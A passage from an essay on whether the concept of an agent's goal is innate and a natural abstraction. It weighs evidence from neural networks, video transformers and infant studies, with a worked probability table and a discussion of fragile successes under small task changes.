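Whether a failure counts against "agent" being a natural abstraction depends on how well the network predicts agents. The natural abstraction hypothesis is about learners that predict the world well, so a network that lacks the concept and also predicts agents badly is hardly evidence against it. The networks of 2021 lacked the concept of a goal, but they also could not predict where the shape would go. It would be much stronger evidence against the hypothesis if a network reliably predicted what agents do in new situations, and careful examination found nothing inside it that corresponded to their goals.

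A failure, like a success, would mainly be evidence about nativism if the network was trained on a baby's own experience, and about naturalness if it was trained without any human data. If the networks trained on a baby's experience succeeded and those trained without human data failed, the most likely explanation would be that babies learn the concept but that it depends on growing up among people.

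Suppose, though, that every kind of strong learner failed, including those trained on babies' experience. We can work out the effect on both questions by starting with 25 per cent on each of the four combinations and inventing a probability of such a general failure under each.

| Combination | Chance that all the learners fail | Probability after they do |
|---|---|---|
| Innate and natural | 10% | 10% |
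| Learned and natural | 2% | 2% |
| Innate and parochial | 70% | 69% |
| Learned and parochial | 20% | 20% |

Confidence that the concept is innate in humans rises from 50 to about 78 per cent, and confidence that it is natural falls from 50 to about 12 per cent. The first change helps nativists, but the second would be a problem for nativists who think evolution built in the concept because it fits the world so well. They would have to explain why evolution produced the concept when so many capable learners did not. They could answer that evolution had hundreds of millions of years and far more agents to learn from. In that case, the learners may have failed for lack of data, and the concept could still be natural.

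### Success that breaks under small changes

Many results are neither clear successes nor clear failures. The video transformer scored 93 per cent on the tool task, but Hein and Diepold found signs that it had not understood the key. In 47 per cent of cases, it at least partly predicted that the shape would move onto the key in its first step, even though the key was usually far away. It also tended to predict that the key would vanish at once, before the shape collected it. In the practice cartoons, the key was always right beside the shape, so the shape reached it on the first step. The transformer had learned this accident of its training along with whatever it had learned about barriers.

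A learner that fails when a task changes slightly may still have the concept. Three-month-olds who practise with sticky mittens attribute goals only to people wearing the same mittens, and the 11-month-olds may have done poorly on the benchmark because the obstacles changed. To judge whether a learner has the concept, we need to know which changes affect its expectations. Moving the key further away should not make it expect the shape to reach the key in one step. Changing a barrier's colour should not affect the route it expects, but opening a gap in the barrier should. A learner that expects agents to take efficient routes will respond to the gap and ignore the colour, while one that has memorised typical scenes may do the reverse.

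Nativists and empiricists can both explain a fragile success. A nativist can say that a learner without the right starting assumptions collects special cases, while an empiricist can say that the training was too uniform. Researchers could test these explanations by varying the practice cartoons more without adding to their number, for example by placing the key at many distances. They would then give the network a change still missing from its training, such as a new kind of barrier. If varying the distance also helped with the new barrier, the network would have learned something general, and the original training would have been too narrow. If every new kind of change needed its own training, the empiricist's explanation would look worse.

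Fragility may also decrease as models improve. When Peng and colleagues removed cues such as gaze and gesture from their descriptions of scenes, the score of one weaker video generator, Kling 2.5 Turbo, fell from 58 to 45 per cent. The best generator, Sora 2 Pro, scored 74 per cent with the most cues and 79 with the fewest. Some of that increase may come from the scoring, because a description with more cues gives a system more to get wrong. But language models have also become less fragile on false-belief stories, where small changes made early models fail and later ones coped much better. A nativist who relied on the early models' mistakes would have had to withdraw the argument within a few years.
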